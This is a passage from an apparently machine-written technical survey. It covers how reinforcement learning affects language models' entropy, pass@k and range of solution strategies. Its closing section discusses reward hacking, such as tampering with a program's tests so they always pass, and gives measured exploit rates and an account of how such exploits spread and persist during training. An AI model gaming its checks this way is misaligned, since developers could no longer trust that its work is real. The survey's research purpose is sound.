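Low entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also trained with a KL penalty towards the base model, using a weight of 0.001. Pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This counts against the idea that the penalty preserves old solutions, although they tested only one weight.

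### Longer training and other tasks

The main evidence on the other side came from ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of updates using GRPO with DAPO's asymmetric clipping, a KL penalty and periodic replacement of the reference model. ProRL reported that prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. Supporters of this view argue that base models have already practised mathematics so much that little is left to discover there, while other kinds of problem leave more room.

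Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who included four of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL's models with far more attempts in *The Invisible Leash?*. They sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the task, and compared the second ProRL model with its base. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but missed 175 that the base model solved.

Some of the gains look real. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a 20-node graph, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts (k) tested. On another graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems in one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%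 and the base model solved 40%.

ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 across five mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. The entropy of the final answers, which Wu and colleagues calculated from 32 samples per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A model can therefore vary its wording and intermediate steps more than before and still reach fewer different answers. Keeping token entropy high, as many of the methods in the previous section do, does not guarantee that the model keeps the solutions it had.

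The number of answers sampled per problem may matter more than the length of training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates. With the original 16 answers per problem, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512 answers, it reached 62.6 in 98 hours and 63.0 in 174 hours. The gain is small. The scores also measure single attempts, so they do not show whether the model can solve more problems.

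Liu and colleagues' explanation resembles the three-action example. When most sampled answers earn a reward, training raises their probabilities, which can lower the probability of a correct solution missing from the sample. A solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of samples of 16 answers but only 0.6% of samples of 512. In simulations with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, no correct token lost probability when the sample was large enough.

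Chen and colleagues attribute more of the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy and make the model less likely to solve other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

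They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although the model stopped solving a larger number of others. A problem with zero successes in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence, so the base model may have been able to solve a few of these problems with more attempts.

In a second, more persuasive experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the model learned to avoid its usual mistakes, which made other answers more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems teach nothing because they offer no correct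 answer to reinforce. That is true of GRPO, which does subtract the average, but not of Chen and colleagues' method.

Results may also differ when the model has to use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, this model solved 81 of 100 when given 64 attempts at each, compared with 77 for the base model. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73.

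These are the main comparisons of which problems models gained and lost:

| Study | Base model | Tasks | Attempts | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, on ProRL | DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 4,096 or 8,192 | 9 | 62 |
| Wu and colleagues, on ProRL | The same | Puzzles, science, programming, facts | 1,024 to 16,384 | 39 | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 256 | Some | More |
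| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Two-step search | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhai and colleagues | The same | Mathematics, without tools or training on it | 64 | 3 | 3 |

The search result is the only clear net gain, and it is based on only six questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, five or more of the six would be gains 11% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also used the fewest attempts, and the base model might have caught up if given more attempts.

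*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described it as an open question whether this training teaches new abilities. The evidence for some premature convergence is stronger. In mathematics, models repeatedly lose the ability to solve problems they could once solve, though usually ones they solved only rarely. A user who asks once is better off with the trained model, but the loss matters when a program can check hundreds of attempts, or when developers want to train the model further on problems it now always fails.

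### Entropy by outcome and by strategy

Yu and colleagues, who had found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones, also split the entropy of whole answers into parts. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer, then

H(answer) = H(outcome) + p₊ H(answer, if correct) + p₋ H(answer, if wrong)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. The entropy of correct answers splits again:

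H(answer, if correct) = H(strategy) + average H(answer within a strategy)

Here, a strategy is the central idea of a solution, such as using algebra or geometry. The full version also separates out correct answers with faulty reasoning, but the example below does not.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. It uses algebra and geometry equally often, with four equally likely wordings for each, and it has 16 equally likely wrong answers. After training, it is correct 90% of the time. In one case it keeps both strategies, and in the other it uses only algebra but has eight wordings for it:

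| Contribution to entropy | Before training | After, both strategies | After, algebra only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variety of wrong answers | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Choice of strategy | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Choice of wording | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| Total | 3.12 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The two trained models have the same accuracy and the same entropy on this problem, but one no longer uses geometry, so it might fail on a similar problem that only geometry can solve.

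To measure this loss, Yu and colleagues grouped correct, soundly reasoned answers by strategy and calculated the exponential of the strategy entropy. This gives an effective number of strategies, which is 2 when the model uses two equally often. They compared this number for each of their trained models with that of the base model. Accuracy below is for a single answer in which the model always picks its most likely token:

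| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% | not reported | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
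| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Accuracy and pass@64 are measured on MATH500. EP-GRPO adjusts the advantages based on the model's uncertainty. The 7B figures for Clip-Cov are from before it broke down.

Every method narrowed the range of strategies, but mostly by a few percent, while accuracy on the larger model roughly doubled. The models therefore probably lost mostly errors, some of which may have been formatting errors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly teaches a model to present its answers properly, and that reasoning improves more slowly. It also examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

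The ranking by accuracy did not match the ranking by entropy. GTPO, whose entropy collapsed early, was nearly as accurate as GRPO on the larger model, but it had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes. Trained models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the smaller models and 1.00 for the larger ones. Yu and colleagues treat this link as exploratory because they had only six smaller models, five larger ones, and one random seed.

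Jin and colleagues found a similar difference between single and repeated attempts when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are the rank correlations between entropy and performance during training:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |

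On four of the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy was more closely linked to pass@64 than to average accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, higher entropy was again associated with lower accuracy.

The timing of the fall may matter too. Petrenko et al. argue that entropy throughout training predicts accuracy better than entropy at the end, because a late fall leaves time to explore first. They found that checkpoints with more accumulated entropy were more accurate. But accumulated entropy grows with every update, and accuracy usually rises during training, so part of this correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect. Their better evidence is that methods whose entropy collapsed early did worse on AppWorld, and that models that kept their entropy were easier to train on a new task.

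### Confidence in wrong answers

When a model's entropy collapses, its probabilities also become less useful for spotting its errors. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in correct and wrong answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO training raised both probabilities but narrowed the gap between them.

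Jin and colleagues also changed the entropy coefficient directly. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse than under plain GRPO. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced it, and 0.002 reduced it more. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a single model.

This overconfidence is a separate problem from the loss of solutions, because a model could keep all its strategies and still assign too much probability to its mistakes. The measure covers only the probabilities of the words in an answer, so it does not show whether the model would also describe itself as certain if asked.

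### Rare behaviour and exploits of the reward

A concentrated policy can still produce something very unlikely if it produces enough answers. The chance that a behaviour with probability p appears at least once in N answers follows the same formula as pass@k:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million answers. Chen and colleagues' training runs sampled 1.2 million answers, going through about 7,500 problems 20 times with eight answers each. Liu and colleagues sampled 20 million in 191 updates, enough for such a behaviour to appear about 20 times.

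The formula assumes that p stays constant, but a fall in entropy can change p. Suppose p is one in a million for the first 100,000 answers and then drops to one in 100 million. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in a million answers falls from 63% to about 10%. Entropy collapse can therefore leave little chance of finding a rare solution, even if training continues for another 900,000 answers.

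The same arithmetic applies to exploits, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task, such as tampering with a program's tests so that they always pass. An exploit seldom spreads after a single occurrence. If one update raised its probability from one in a million to two in a million, it would still take 500,000 answers on average for the exploit to occur again. An exploit spreads faster if the update also makes it more likely on other problems, as can happen in a neural network.

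GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the model cannot solve otherwise, because rare successes get the largest advantages. If every other answer in the group also succeeds, the exploit's advantage is zero.

Measurements of exploits before and after training mostly concern behaviour that was already fairly common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a task where they could exploit the tests, then measured how often they did so on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems:

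| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | not given | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | not given | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | not given | 3% | 17% |

All three models were trained on synthetic examples before reinforcement learning, and only the Qwen3-8B figures separate the effects of the two stages. If 3% of answers contain the exploit, a group of eight will include at least one such answer 22% of the time, so finding the exploit takes almost no exploration.

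However, the initial exploit rate is a poor predictor of when reward hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first update at which at least half of the sampled answers use an exploit. Models that exploited the reward more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and a model that rarely exploited it could find an exploit during training and amplify it quickly. Onset also depends on the rest of the training setup.

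Testing a model before training cannot rule out rare exploits either. By Wu and colleagues' bound, a behaviour that never appears in 8,192 samples could still have a probability of about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would appear about 370 times in a million training answers. Ruling out a probability above one in a million would take about three million samples with no occurrences.

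Once an exploit dominates, low entropy helps keep it in place. Suppose the exploit accounts for 99.9% of answers when the developers notice it and correct the reward. Only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers would then include anything else. In the remaining groups, all eight answers fail and receive the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. Training that gives every failure a reward of −1, as Chen and colleagues did, would still make the exploit less likely.

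More entropy during training would leave the model more alternatives to return to. But, as in CoastRunners, it could also help the model find the exploit sooner.
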